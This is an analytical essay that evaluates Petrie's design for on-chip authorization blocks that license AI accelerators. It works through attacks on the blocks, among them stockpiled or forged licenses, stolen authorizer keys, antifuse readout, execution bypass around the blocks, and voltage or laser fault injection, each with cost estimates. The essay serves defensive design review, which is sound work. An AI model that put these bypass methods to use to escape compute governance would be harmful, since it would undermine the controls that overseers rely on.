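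The authorizer can run tests that are too large for a block. It sees every nonce that owners submit, and at 16 bytes each, 3.65 × 10<sup>13</sup> nonces would fit in under 600 terabytes. If the generators work properly, the chance of any repeat among that many nonces is about two in a trillion, so a repeat would be strong evidence of a fault or interference. The tests might also reveal less obvious patterns. *Tuning in to random numbers*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that a disturbed bank card failed 160 of the 188 tests in a standard NIST suite, compared with one before the disturbance. A dishonest owner could hold back suspicious nonces, but would then request fewer licenses than the registered chips should need.

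### Blocks that count instead

Because random number generators are hard to verify, Petrie proposes leaving them out of some blocks. Such a block builds its nonce from its identity number and a count of the licenses it has used. It stores the count in antifuses, memory cells that it writes by making a permanent connection. Each license uses up one antifuse bit, so the next nonce is always different.

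One license a day for five years uses 1,825 bits, and Petrie allows 2,000 per block. The remaining 175 bits cover 35 extra licenses a year. Each restart uses an extra license, so an owner who restarted a chip more often than about every ten days could run out of bits before the five years were up. Two licenses a day, the rate in Petrie's nonce estimate, would take 3,650 bits. A block with no bits left can never accept another license, so the number of bits also limits the chip's working life.

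Writing an antifuse takes a higher voltage than ordinary logic uses. Petrie expects several blocks to share one circuit that supplies this voltage, and notes that an attacker might disable that circuit. The count would then stay the same, and the last license would remain valid. To guard against this, the block can write the bit first, read it back, and raise the usage allowance only if the bit has changed. With the circuit disabled, the chip would then get no new allowance and would stop working.

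Counters also make stockpiling possible again, because anyone can work out a block's next hundred nonces in advance. An authorizer that signed licenses for all of them would give the owner a hundred days of use. Even if it signed only one a day, an owner could leave the chip idle and save them up. Petrie's plan to mix several kinds of block in each chip helps, because an attacker would have to stockpile licenses for the counting blocks and also break the random number generators in the random-nonce blocks. Saved licenses are useless while the random-nonce blocks have no allowance, and interfering with the generators doesn't affect the counters.

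## Can a license be forged, or the issuer's keys stolen?

An attacker who can't reuse an old license needs a new one that the authorizer never meant to issue. For the main block in Petrie's design, the attacker must either work out the authorizer's private key from the public key on the chip or steal it from the authorizer.

Opening the chip doesn't help an attacker forge a license or steal the issuer's private key, because the authorization block contains only the public key. Petrie's design hardwires that key in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are part of the chip's wiring. Measuring the chip's power use, which can reveal a stored secret, doesn't help either.

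In ECDSA, the private key is a number *d*, and the public key is a point *Q* on an elliptic curve:

*Q* = *d* × *G*

Here *G* is a fixed, publicly known point, and the multiplication means adding *G* to itself *d* times under the curve's own rule for addition. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second. On a typical 256-bit curve, the best generally known method for recovering *d* from *Q* on an ordinary computer takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second.

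### The price of a fixed key

The manufacturer prints the key with the same masks, or stencils, as the rest of the circuit. Every chip made with those masks has the same key, and nobody can change the key or the algorithm afterward. A hardwired block therefore has no crypto agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines as the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms while preserving security and keeping systems running.

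The 2024 firmware design is more flexible because it keeps the regulator's public key in the firmware, where the manufacturer can replace it with a signed update. But anyone who steals the manufacturer's signing key can also replace the regulator's key, so Petrie treats the signing key as a second target for thieves, one that hardwired blocks remove.

A spare public key in each block would not restore much flexibility, because the authorizer would have to send the block a message to retire a stolen key, and a thief could keep that message from reaching the chip. A block that required two signatures from the start, under different keys or different schemes, would be safer, but its circuit would be larger or slower.

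### If the signature scheme fails

A large enough quantum computer could recover *d* from *Q* with Shor's algorithm. ShiftArray's *Quantum Computing May Be Closer to Breaking Modern Cryptography Than Previously Thought* reports an estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, might be enough for a 256-bit curve, down from earlier projections of several million. Existing machines are still far smaller.

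Mathematical advances are another danger. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so the announcement does not show whether ECDSA is affected. They said that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

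If ECDSA were broken while a million chips with hardwired ECDSA blocks were in use, lawful owners could carry on as before, because the authorizer's licenses would still be valid. The blocks would also still stop any chip whose holder couldn't carry out the attack, which might be most holders if the attack required a quantum computer or an unpublished method. But anyone with the recovered private key could license stolen chips indefinitely. The authorizer could neither revoke the key nor update the blocks' signature check, so it would have to replace the chips or guard them physically.

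Even an expensive attack could be worthwhile. If recovering one private key cost $10 million, an attacker with 10,000 chips would pay $1,000 per chip.

Unlike encrypted messages, which a spy can store now and read when the cipher fails, licenses can't usefully be forged years late: one forged in 2040 is no use to someone who wanted to run a chip in 2030. ECDSA therefore only has to stay secure while the chips are in service, but even that may be too long. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a US executive order of June 2026 requires high-value systems to move to post-quantum signatures by 2031. Chips whose design starts now would probably still be in use then, and replacement is the only remedy for hardwired blocks. Matishak and Martin also quote a National Security Agency warning that buying systems without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement".

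### Choosing a post-quantum scheme

Petrie proposes that some blocks on each chip use quantum-resistant signatures. NIST has selected three such schemes. ML-DSA and FN-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which turn any message into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse.

Recent results make the lattice schemes a less comfortable choice for a circuit that nobody can update. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm against the kind of structured lattice that ML-DSA and FN-DSA use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found no practical threat. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations against the smallest version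 of ML-DSA. The algorithm gains its advantage as one parameter, the degree, grows very large. Ryan (2026) points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standardized schemes fix the degree at 1,024 or less.

NIST (2026) likewise remains confident in its standards. But CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends systems whose schemes users can replace quickly, which rules out hardwired blocks. CIRG's other recommendations, to choose the highest security level that fits and to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, suit these blocks better.

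A newer lattice scheme, HAWK, has fared worse. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes how researchers used an AI model to weaken it significantly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the released attack should recover a key for a reduced version, HAWK-256, in about three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. HAWK was only a candidate for standardization, so no production system had to change, but a chip with HAWK already hardwired could not have been updated to use another scheme.

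SLH-DSA looks like the most cautious choice, because it depends on the fewest assumptions. The drawback is its size.

### What post-quantum blocks would cost

ML-DSA works with polynomials, each a list of 256 numbers. *Design-Space Exploration of Post-Quantum Cryptography Acceleration on an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) gives the upper limit for those numbers as 8,380,417, so each one takes 23 bits. A single polynomial therefore fills 5,888 bits of memory, or about 35,000 transistors in ordinary six-transistor memory cells. That is nearly all of the 40,000 transistors that Petrie allows for an entire block. Checking a signature involves several polynomials as well as the arithmetic circuits.

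ML-DSA also makes the licenses larger. According to *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain* (2026), an ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level. An ECDSA signature on a 256-bit curve takes 64 bytes. Separate ML-DSA licenses for 10,000 blocks would total 24 to 46 megabytes per chip. A data center can easily handle that amount, but the wiring that delivers the licenses to the blocks would have to carry much more data.

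SLH-DSA does without the polynomial arithmetic, but published circuits for it are still large. Tomasi, Schöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient TCitH-Based Alternatives to SLH-DSA*, built a chip design for another post-quantum scheme, Mirath, that takes up 58% less area than a comparable SLH-DSA design. The circuit for AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data with a shared key, accounts for 4.75% of the Mirath design. The SLH-DSA design is therefore about as large as 50 of those AES circuits:

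1 / (0.0475 × 0.42) ≈ 50

The smallest AES circuit described by Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues has the equivalent of 2,400 logic gates. Fifty of these circuits would have 120,000 gates, or about 480,000 transistors, which is twelve times Petrie's allowance. If each SLH-DSA block were that size, 10,000 blocks would use 6% of an H100's transistors, and 500 would use 0.3%.

This is a rough guide. The AES circuit in the Mirath design has more functions than the smallest AES circuit and is probably larger. On the other hand, both designs include a processor and can create signatures, whereas an authorization block only has to check them.

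A chip could have a few hundred post-quantum blocks among thousands of smaller ECDSA blocks. An attacker who could forge ECDSA licenses would only have to physically disable the post-quantum blocks, but even a few hundred alterations would ruin most chips unless each one almost always succeeded.

More complicated circuits are also more likely to contain design errors. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) reports a defect in its ML-DSA hardware that had passed the full set of standard tests, which compare outputs with known correct answers. Checking the hardware against a reference program on hundreds of thousands of random inputs caught such faults. The engineers could correct the design because it ran on a reconfigurable chip, but a similar defect in a hardwired block would be permanent. If it made the block accept invalid signatures, attackers could forge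 licenses without breaking the underlying mathematics.

### Blocks that share a secret key

Petrie also proposes blocks that use AES-256, in which the block and the authorizer hold the same 256-bit secret. The block issues a nonce, the authorizer encrypts it with the secret and returns the result, and the block does the same calculation and compares the results. Even a quantum computer would need around 2<sup>128</sup> steps to find the secret by search. AES-256 has 14 rounds, and the attack on AES that Anthropic published in July covers only seven of the ten rounds of the smaller AES-128 and is still impractical.

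Petrie puts the size of an AES circuit protected against power measurements at 20 µm² on a 40-nanometer manufacturing process, which is far too small. A simple gate at 40 nanometers takes up roughly 0.7 to 1 µm², so 20 µm² fits 20 to 30 gates, and even the smallest AES circuit needs 2,400. Protected versions need around 6,000 gates, or some 4,000 to 6,000 µm², which is 200 to 300 times Petrie's figure. Petrie cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), whose main result is a relative saving of at least 55% in area over an earlier protected design.

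Petrie's conclusion still holds after the correction. At four transistors per gate, 6,000 gates make 24,000 transistors, fewer than in an ECDSA block. About 33,000 such circuits would fit in 1% of an H100's transistors, consistent with Petrie's claim of "tens of thousands". AES-256 needs somewhat more transistors than AES-128, and the stored secret adds a little, but neither changes the estimate much.

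Handling the secrets is the greater burden. Someone has to generate a different secret for every block, write it into the chip at a trusted facility and give the authorizer a copy. For a million chips with 1,000 AES blocks each, the authorizer's list would take up 32 gigabytes. Anyone who copied that list, which would fit on a memory stick, could license every AES block in the fleet.

### Blocks that use no cryptography

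Petrie's last type of block would remain secure even if every cipher and signature scheme failed. The manufacturer fills each block with *N* random bits, stored in antifuses, and gives the authorizer a copy. The nonce selects *k* of those positions, and a valid license consists of the *k* bits stored there. An attacker who doesn't know them has to guess. But every license reveals some of the bits to the chip's owner, which weakens the scheme.

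Petrie's example has *N* = 10,000 bits in total and *k* = 50 bits in each license. The owner would receive about 100 licenses in five years, counting monthly licenses and extra ones for restarts. These would reveal at most 5,000 bits, half of the total, so the owner would know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next license and have to guess the other 25. Petrie adds a one-second delay to each attempt, so trying all 2<sup>25</sup> combinations would take about a year. On average, the search would succeed in half that time.

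This estimate holds only if the block keeps asking for the same 50 bits after a wrong answer. If it draws a new nonce after each failure, some nonces will happen to ask mostly for bits that the owner already knows. Let *r* be the share of bits already revealed. The owner gets each requested bit right with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)/2, so the chance of guessing a whole license is

*p* = ((1 + *r*)/2)<sup>*k*</sup>

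With half the bits revealed, *p* is 0.75<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 1.8 million. At one attempt a second, the owner would need 20 days on average instead of a year.

Petrie's assumption about the revealed bits errs in the other direction, because different licenses will often reveal the same bits. After 100 licenses, about 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or 39%, of the total has been revealed. That raises the average time to about two years, even with a new nonce for every attempt. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the design and on the share revealed.

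| Stored bits (*N*) | Bits per license (*k*) | Share already revealed | Average time to guess one license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | None | 36 million years |
| 10,000 | 50 | 39% (expected after 100 licenses) | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50% (worst case) | 20 days |
| 20,000 | 50 | 25% (worst case) | 500 years |
| 20,000 | 100 | 50% (worst case) | 100,000 years |

A designer can therefore gain an enormous margin by doubling both numbers, though this requires twice as many antifuses. Issuing fewer, longer licenses also helps, as does keeping the same nonce until the block receives the right answer or loses power. The margin has to be large because an owner can guess in every block of every chip at the same time. If each attempt gets a new nonce and a block takes 20 days to unlock on average, an owner would unlock all 1,000 blocks on one chip in about five months, and all the blocks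 on 10,000 such chips in about eleven months.

These blocks work best against a thief who has no record of the stolen chip's past licenses, the case in the first row of the table. An owner who has saved every license for five years poses the greater threat.

### Reading secrets out of the chip

Both of these alternative types of block store secrets, usually in antifuses, which manufacturers have long sold as highly secure memory. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) showed that a laboratory can recover data from a widely used type of antifuse memory in an ordinary 40-nanometer microcontroller, in little more than a day per device. The simple form of their method recovers neighboring rows of bits in combination, not each bit separately. Accelerators use much finer processes, and nobody appears to have published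 a similar result for them, but a designer should assume that a well-equipped attacker can read a stored secret.

The main ECDSA block holds no secrets for an attacker to read, so it doesn't matter here that Petrie's blocks lie exposed across the chip with no single protective boundary, which is Ansari's criticism of the design. Blocks that count licenses aren't affected either, since their count isn't secret.

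The most important protection for the AES and *k*-of-*N* blocks is that each has its own secret. If a whole fleet shared one AES key, an attacker could sacrifice a single chip to learn it and then license all the others. With unique secrets, the attacker learns only how to license the chip they examined, which may no longer work. Even if every chip survived and took only one day to examine, a laboratory with one machine would need 27 years for 10,000 chips. Having many blocks adds to the work, because their secrets are scattered across the chip.

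Side channels are more worrying in one way, because they can leave the chip intact. A side channel is any physical effect, such as power use or electromagnetic emission, that varies with the secret data inside a circuit. Petrie's defenses are calculations that always take the same time and circuits that even out these signals. For instance, a *k*-of-*N* block should compare all 50 bits before accepting or rejecting a license, since a quicker rejection could show which bit was wrong. Such defenses are seldom complete. Moradi and colleagues added one to their small AES circuit and found that some sophisticated attacks still succeeded, while Zhang and colleagues' design withstood the attacks they tried.

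Physical unclonable functions, which Petrie mentions as an alternative to antifuses, derive a secret from tiny accidental differences between chips. This avoids storing the secret in readable cells, but the circuit still has to use it, so it could leak through side channels.

### Stealing the authorizer's keys

A thief who copied the authorizer's private key could forge licenses without a laboratory. Petrie would keep the key in hardware security modules, guarded devices that create signatures without releasing the key. This makes the key difficult to copy, but an intruder who can send requests to the module can still obtain genuine licenses until the authorizer discovers the abuse and shuts the intruder out. A copied key keeps working even after that, for as long as chips accept it.

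The number of licenses makes the key harder to guard. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, would need about 23,000 signatures a second. People could not review that many, so automated systems would need access to the key around the clock. The authorizer could reduce the load to about 23 signatures a second by signing one list of nonces for each chip, if every block could check that its own nonce was on the list. The authorizer could also compare the number of licenses it issues with the number of registered chips, which would expose large-scale abuse of the signing service but not the use of a copied key elsewhere.

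Quorum signing requires several parties to approve each license, so a thief can't steal the whole key from one place. In the 2024 design, Petrie suggests that licenses might need signatures from, say, two-thirds of the approved regulators. The simplest way is to attach several signatures to each license, but then every block has to check them all. Threshold cryptography instead divides one private key into shares. For a quorum of two out of three, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, with each party holding one other point on the line. Any two parties have enough points to determine the line, but a thief who steals only one point learns nothing about the key. With suitable protocols, the parties can produce an ordinary signature without ever assembling the key, so the circuit on the chip stays the same.

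If a thief had a 5% chance each year of stealing any one share, and the thefts were independent, the yearly chance of stealing a quorum would be 0.7% if it took two of three shares and 0.1% if it took three of five. Real thefts may not be independent, because parties that all use the same model of security module could lose their shares to the same flaw. Standards for threshold schemes are also unfinished. NIST scheduled preview talks for its call on these schemes as late as October 2026.

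Using a separate key for each batch of chips limits the damage from a theft, provided the keys are not all stored in the same vault. To keep any one key from unlocking more than 10,000 of a million chips, the authorizer would need at least 100 keys. Because Petrie's design hardwires the keys, the manufacturer would also need 100 versions of at least one mask.

Designers could also divide the keys within each chip, since the masks already define each block separately. If different authorizers held the keys to different blocks, a thief would have to steal from all of them to run the chip, but any one authorizer could also halt it alone.

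The next table compares thefts and breaks for a million chips with 10,000 ECDSA blocks each.

| What the attacker has | Chips unlocked | Cost of each further chip |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, physically altered | 1 | Most of the work again |
| The private key for a batch of 10,000 | Up to 10,000 | Almost nothing within the batch |
| A single private key for the whole fleet | Up to 1,000,000 | Almost nothing |
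| A cheap way to break ECDSA | Up to 1,000,000, whatever the number of keys | Almost nothing |

The attacker still has to possess the chips, but for a project that already holds 10,000 from one batch, stealing one key would achieve as much as successfully altering all 10,000. If the theft cost $50 million, including bribes, that would be $5,000 per chip.

Mixing block types helps here too, because a stolen ECDSA key can't unlock an AES block. But this protection is weaker if the authorizer keeps its signing keys and its list of AES secrets in the same building, under the same administrators, because one break-in could expose both.

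## Can the chip be run around the blocks, or the check be upset by faults?

An attacker who has no license that the chip would normally accept, old or forged, can still try to use the chip. One way is to use only the parts that no block controls. Another is to disturb a block while it checks a license, so that it accepts a false one. Neither method requires changing the circuit, so an attack that works on one chip may work on every chip of the same design.

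### Work that avoids the blocks

Petrie uses the term "execution bypass" for rewriting a program so that it runs only on paths without blocks. If blocks controlled only the matrix units, which do most of an accelerator's arithmetic for AI, a program could do the same multiplications on the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units. An H100 would then run at roughly a tenth of its speed, so 10,000 chips would do the work of about 1,000.

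The defense is to put authorization blocks on operations that every useful program needs. Petrie's two examples are addition and data routing, since programs have to add numbers and move them between memory and the arithmetic units.

Auditors would then examine the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for computation or data. They could treat this as a shortest-path problem, giving each block a length of one and everything else a length of zero. A program would find the shortest route from the chip's inputs to its outputs. If that route has length zero, the chip has a bypass. If it has length three, every route passes through at least three blocks. Known algorithms solve this problem quickly, even on very large networks.

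The audit also has to cover circuits that customers never use. Manufacturers build test and debugging connections into chips and usually disable them before sale. These connections can carry data around the normal paths. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on a commercial microcontroller that re-enabled disabled processor cores and debugging ports. Auditors should therefore treat disabled connections as open routes.

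Even if an audit finds no route across the chip that avoids the blocks, a core may be able to work for a long time on data that has passed the blocks at its entrance, without sending anything out. The audit therefore also has to look at loops inside each core, and at how much work an attacker can get from each operation that a block counts.

### Meters that undercount and halts that fail

In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, the meter, the check against the allowance and the halting mechanism are separate, and an attacker could target any of them. The attacker might tamper with signal wires so that the meter counts too few clock cycles, run the chip in an unusual way that avoids the check, or disable the halting mechanism.

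Petrie suggests guarding against a false meter by taking several readings and comparing them, since AI chips probably have more than one hardware clock. A mismatch must carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current license, because otherwise the attacker could keep trying. Petrie would tie the check to operations that the chip performs often and cannot easily do without. The paper has no specific defense for the halt, because the defense depends on how the manufacturer builds the halt.

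An authorization block combines all three functions in one small circuit and halts by not performing the next operation. It sends no stop signal to another part of the chip, so an attacker has none to intercept.

However, each block counts only its own operations, which may be a poor measure of the chip's total work. Take a switch that carries numbers between memory and the arithmetic units. To multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, the chip performs about 2*n*<sup>3</sup> operations and moves at least 3*n*<sup>2</sup> numbers, two matrices in and one out. The work done for each number moved is therefore

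2*n*<sup>3</sup> / 3*n*<sup>2</sup> = 2*n*/3

The chip performs about 85 operations for each number moved when *n* = 128 and about 683 when *n* = 1,024, so a program that handles its data in larger pieces can get eight times as much arithmetic from the same allowance. Programmers already do this for speed, so even honest owners would get more arithmetic from their licenses this way.

The size of the pieces depends on how much memory lies beyond the switch. A core's own memory is small, so a switch at the entrance to a core leaves less room for stretching the allowance than one at the edge of the chip. Adders, the blocks that perform additions, measure arithmetic more directly than switches do. If a chip needs both its switches and its adders to work, moving less data won't help once the adders' allowance runs out.

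### Every block, or only most of them?

Petrie is inconsistent about whether an attacker must defeat every block or only a majority. The difference matters little for circuit editing, where one mistake can ruin the chip, but it matters a great deal for an attack that leaves the chip intact. If such an attack had an independent 52% chance of getting past each of 10,000 blocks, it would almost always defeat a majority but would have practically no chance of defeating them all.

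The standard that applies depends on whether the chip can work with faulty parts. Petrie argues that one broken part makes the whole computation wrong. That is true if the program uses the broken part, but manufacturers design large chips to work without some of their parts, because few are made without defects. The full H100 design has 144 cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, and the main server version has 132 of them active. An attacker could likewise test each core and send work only to those that give correct answers.

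Imagine a chip with 75 blocks in each of 132 cores, or 9,900 in total. The attacker needs to defeat all 75 blocks in each core they want to use, and can ignore the other cores. If the attack gets past each block 99% of the time, the share of usable cores is

0.99<sup>75</sup> ≈ 47%

Nearly half the chip's arithmetic would then be available. If the chip needed all 9,900 blocks, the chance of success would be less than one in 10<sup>43</sup>. Dividing the chip into cores that work separately therefore removes nearly all the protection that the total number of blocks seems to give.

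Blocks on paths that every core depends on restore much of the protection. If the chip has another 1,000 blocks on these shared paths, the attacker must defeat all of them before any core is useful. With a 99% chance of defeating each block, the attacker has about a one in 23,000 chance of defeating them all. But some shared parts have spares too. The full H100 design, for example, has room for six stacks of memory, and the version on sale uses five. A designer should therefore count only the blocks on parts that the chip cannot work without.

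The A100 simulation by Ma and Forzani gives some idea of where those are. They restricted one part of the chip at a time and measured the effect on prefill, when a language model processes a prompt, and decode, when it generates the answer. The table shows the loss of speed when they cut each resource to one-eighth or made the delay eight times longer.

| Restricted part | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
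|---|---|---|
| Size of the shared cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay in reaching the shared cache | 3% | 80% |
| Clock speed of external memory | 60% | 68% |
| Clock speed of the on-chip interconnect | 87% | 59% |

The simulation measured slowdowns in running models, whereas a halted block would stop its path completely, and training might behave differently. Still, it suggests that controlling the size of the shared cache would do little to stop some workloads, while all the workloads tested depend heavily on the interconnect, which carries data between the cores and the rest of the memory system. It is probably best to put blocks on the interconnect, on the paths to external memory, and inside every core. This may conflict with Petrie's plan to place blocks where signals have time to spare, because the most useful paths are also among the busiest.

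Designers could instead make the chip stop whenever any core that worked at the factory loses its allowance. The attacker would then have to defeat every block, as Petrie assumes. But the circuit that enforced this rule would be a single point of failure, and one defective block could disable a lawful owner's whole chip.

### What logic locking shows about placement

Logic locking is an older technique for making a circuit depend on a key. The designer adds gates that produce wrong results unless the chip holds the right key, so that a dishonest factory can't sell working extra copies. *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking* (Engels, Hoffmann and Paar, 2022) divides most attacks into three classes: extracting the key, removing the lock, and adding circuitry that bypasses it.

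A lock's position in a circuit can affect whether an attacker can bypass it. In *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking*, Tambe, Lodge and colleagues (2026) tested a lock that uses a constantly changing stream of secret bits. When they placed it only at the outputs of three small test circuits, an attacker with the circuit's design could read the correct signals just before they reached the lock. This bypass gave the right answer in every test, even on a circuit that held the wrong key. The lock itself worked as intended, since the locked output of the largest circuit was wrong in all 200 tests.

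In the next version, the locks were inside the circuits, where one locked signal affected others further along. Removing each lock in isolation now gave wrong answers in 99 of 100 tests on the largest circuit. But an attacker who knew where the locks were and corrected the signals in the right order still recovered the whole function. Hiding the locations wasn't a reliable defense. The largest circuit had about 10<sup>45</sup> possible sets of locations, but anyone who knew how the designers chose them could work them out with little computation.

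*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) reports that existing attacks broke several leading locks with little computation, though not the new lock it proposes. According to *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (2026), a lock that withstands SAT attacks, in which a program deduces the key by logic, may still be broken by analyzing the circuit's structure. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) counts a removal attack as successful if it restores "useful functionality". That is also the right test for an accelerator, since one with only half its circuitry working may still be useful.

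These results apply only partly to authorization blocks. The attackers in these studies mostly work on a design file, and once they remove a lock from the file, a factory could use it to make unlocked chips. Someone who holds finished chips would still have to alter each one. The main authorization block also has no secret key to extract.

The essential logic of an authorization block is not secret, a weakness that some logic locks try to avoid. Anyone with the design knows what an adder or a switch should do and could build a replacement, so the block has to make the replacement physically difficult to install. Engels and colleagues conclude that logic locking hinders most attackers but fails against a determined malicious foundry, which can change the circuit before it makes the chip.

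### How a fault can upset the check

A digital circuit gives correct results only if each signal settles before the next clock tick. A brief drop in voltage can make a signal arrive late, and a pulse of light or electromagnetic energy can change a value directly. Most of these faults crash the chip or do nothing useful to an attacker. In fault injection, the attacker looks for the rare fault that changes a security decision.

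Engels and colleagues point out that every signature check ends in a choice between accepting and rejecting, however strong the cryptography, which gives an attacker a small target. They were writing about changes made at the factory, but a fault that turns "reject" into "accept" would have the same effect for a moment. A fault could also change the allowance counter. If the counter has 48 bits, changing the highest from 0 to 1 adds about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, or 39 hours of use at a billion operations a second. Petrie suggests redundant counters as a defense against circuit editing, and they would also help against faults if the block stopped whenever their values differed.

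According to Ansari, commercially available equipment is enough to aim voltage glitches at either target. Petrie proposes three defenses: thousands of physically separate circuits, random timing for each circuit's critical checks, and glitch detectors that reset the allowance.

The case for many circuits rests on multiplying probabilities. Suppose an attack is so good that each of 10,000 independent blocks gives way with probability 0.999. The chance that all of them give way together is

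0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>

or about one in 22,000. But this is the chance for a single attempt. A failed glitch often leaves the chip undamaged, and a block that has accepted a false license keeps its allowance while the power stays on. The attacker can therefore try again and add to the blocks already unlocked.

A much weaker attack might have only a one-in-1,000 chance of getting past each block. If a single disturbance reaches every block, and the blocks' chances are independent, unlocking all 10,000 takes about 9,800 attempts on average, compared with 1,000 for a single block. At one attempt a second, that is less than three hours. If the attacker has to target the blocks one by one, it takes ten million attempts, or 116 days, to gain perhaps a few days of use. Having many blocks therefore protects the chip well against local disturbances but poorly against those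 that reach the whole chip.

Random timing helps against these wider disturbances. If each block makes its decision at a random one of 1,000 possible moments, a brief disturbance hits only about ten of the 10,000 blocks at the moment they decide. The three-hour attack then takes nearly four months. Random timing doesn't help if the disturbance lasts for the whole check. The timing also has to be unpredictable, but an attacker may be able to interfere with the random number generator, and the blocks that count licenses don't have one.

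Glitch detectors can undo an attacker's progress by relocking blocks that have already been unlocked. Suppose that each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of unlocking a locked block, while an unlocked block has a 50% chance of detecting the disturbance and resetting its allowance. However long the attacker continued, only about 0.2% of the blocks would be unlocked at any time. Even a 1% chance of detection would keep about nine-tenths of them locked. But if the detectors don't respond to the kind of disturbance the attacker uses, the three-hour attack still works.

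Raspberry Pi publicly tested similar defenses on the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. Muench and colleagues describe five attacks that, despite the chip's dedicated fault countermeasures, broke its secure boot, which is meant to run only approved software. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes the company's July 2025 revision, which fixed the flaws in the start-up code, added defenses there and changed the circuitry around the one-time-programmable memory. The revision did not stop attackers from reading data out of the memory's antifuses.

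Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, published in January 2025, draws lessons that bear on all three of Petrie's defenses. The company concluded that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked and how hard it was to inject several faults reliably when their timing was uncertain, and that laser attacks were cheaper and simpler than it had thought. Specialists it hired found that the detectors missed enough voltage glitches to make attacks feasible, and that electromagnetic faults did not set them off. The specialists could also measure the chip's random delays from outside.

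An attacker had to upset only one or two decisions on the RP2350, so its defeat doesn't show that thousands of blocks would fail. But some of the successful attackers were individuals on limited budgets, while the main adversary Petrie considers has $1 billion. The revision helped only new chips, and for two of the flaws Raspberry Pi had no remedy for chips already sold. Owners of accelerators with hardwired blocks could also be left without a remedy.

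### Thousands of blocks, one power supply

Petrie describes the blocks as independent but offers no test of this. They would be physically separate, but identical blocks on one chip would share a power supply, a clock and a design. A voltage drop that slows one could slow them all. A logical flaw that makes one block accept a malformed license would be present in all of them.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the chance that an attack finds a shared weakness and defeats every block together. Otherwise, each of the *n* blocks gives way independently with probability *q*. The chance of defeating them all is

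*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*<sup>*n*</sup>

The table uses *q* = 0.999, as before.

| Chance of a shared weakness (*c*) | 1,000 blocks | 10,000 blocks | 100,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.0045% | Effectively zero |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 37% | 1% | 1% |

A 1% chance of a shared weakness makes an attack on 10,000 blocks about 220 times as likely to succeed, and adding another 90,000 blocks barely changes the attack's chance of success. Beyond a certain number of blocks, the designer gains more by reducing the chance of a shared weakness than by adding blocks.

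Varying the design of the blocks is the main way to reduce the risk. If a chip had four kinds of block, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal weakness, the chance that all four had one would be one in 100 million. The real figure would be higher, because all four kinds would still share the power supply and the clock.

Petrie proposes two ways to vary the blocks, which protect against different failures. The manufacturer could generate several physical layouts from the same circuit code. A disturbance might then affect the layouts differently, but a mistake in the code would appear in all of them. The manufacturer could also base the blocks on different cryptography, so that they don't share mistakes in the signature check. But if they all use the same allowance counter, a fault that raises the counter would defeat all of them without affecting the cryptography. The counters and the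 connections to the essential logic should therefore differ as well.

The different kinds of authorization block also have to control the same parts of the chip. If half the cores had ECDSA blocks and the other half had AES blocks, an attacker who could defeat only the ECDSA blocks would still gain the use of half the cores. Every core and every shared path should have several kinds of block, so that a weakness in one kind does not unlock any part of the chip.

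### Is there room for the defenses?

Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors per block leaves little room for such defenses. Petrie does not appear to have published a reply, but the main ECDSA block does not need two of the defenses Ansari lists, circuits that always take the same time and random masking of data, because they only protect secrets and the block holds none. Other blocks might use protected AES circuits, which need about 24,000 transistors and leave 16,000 for everything else.

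The objection is stronger for fault defenses in the main block. The signature circuit uses nearly 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors. At roughly 20 transistors per stored bit, a 128-bit nonce and a 48-bit counter need about 3,500 more. That leaves around 500 for the random number generator, the essential logic and the control circuits, so little or nothing remains for glitch detectors or a second counter. The signature circuit's own memory might hold some of these bits, but the budget would still be very tight.

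Giving each block more transistors would solve this. At 200,000 per block, five times Petrie's figure, 10,000 blocks would use 2.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari's point is therefore a stronger objection to the published block size than to the idea of putting many blocks on a chip.

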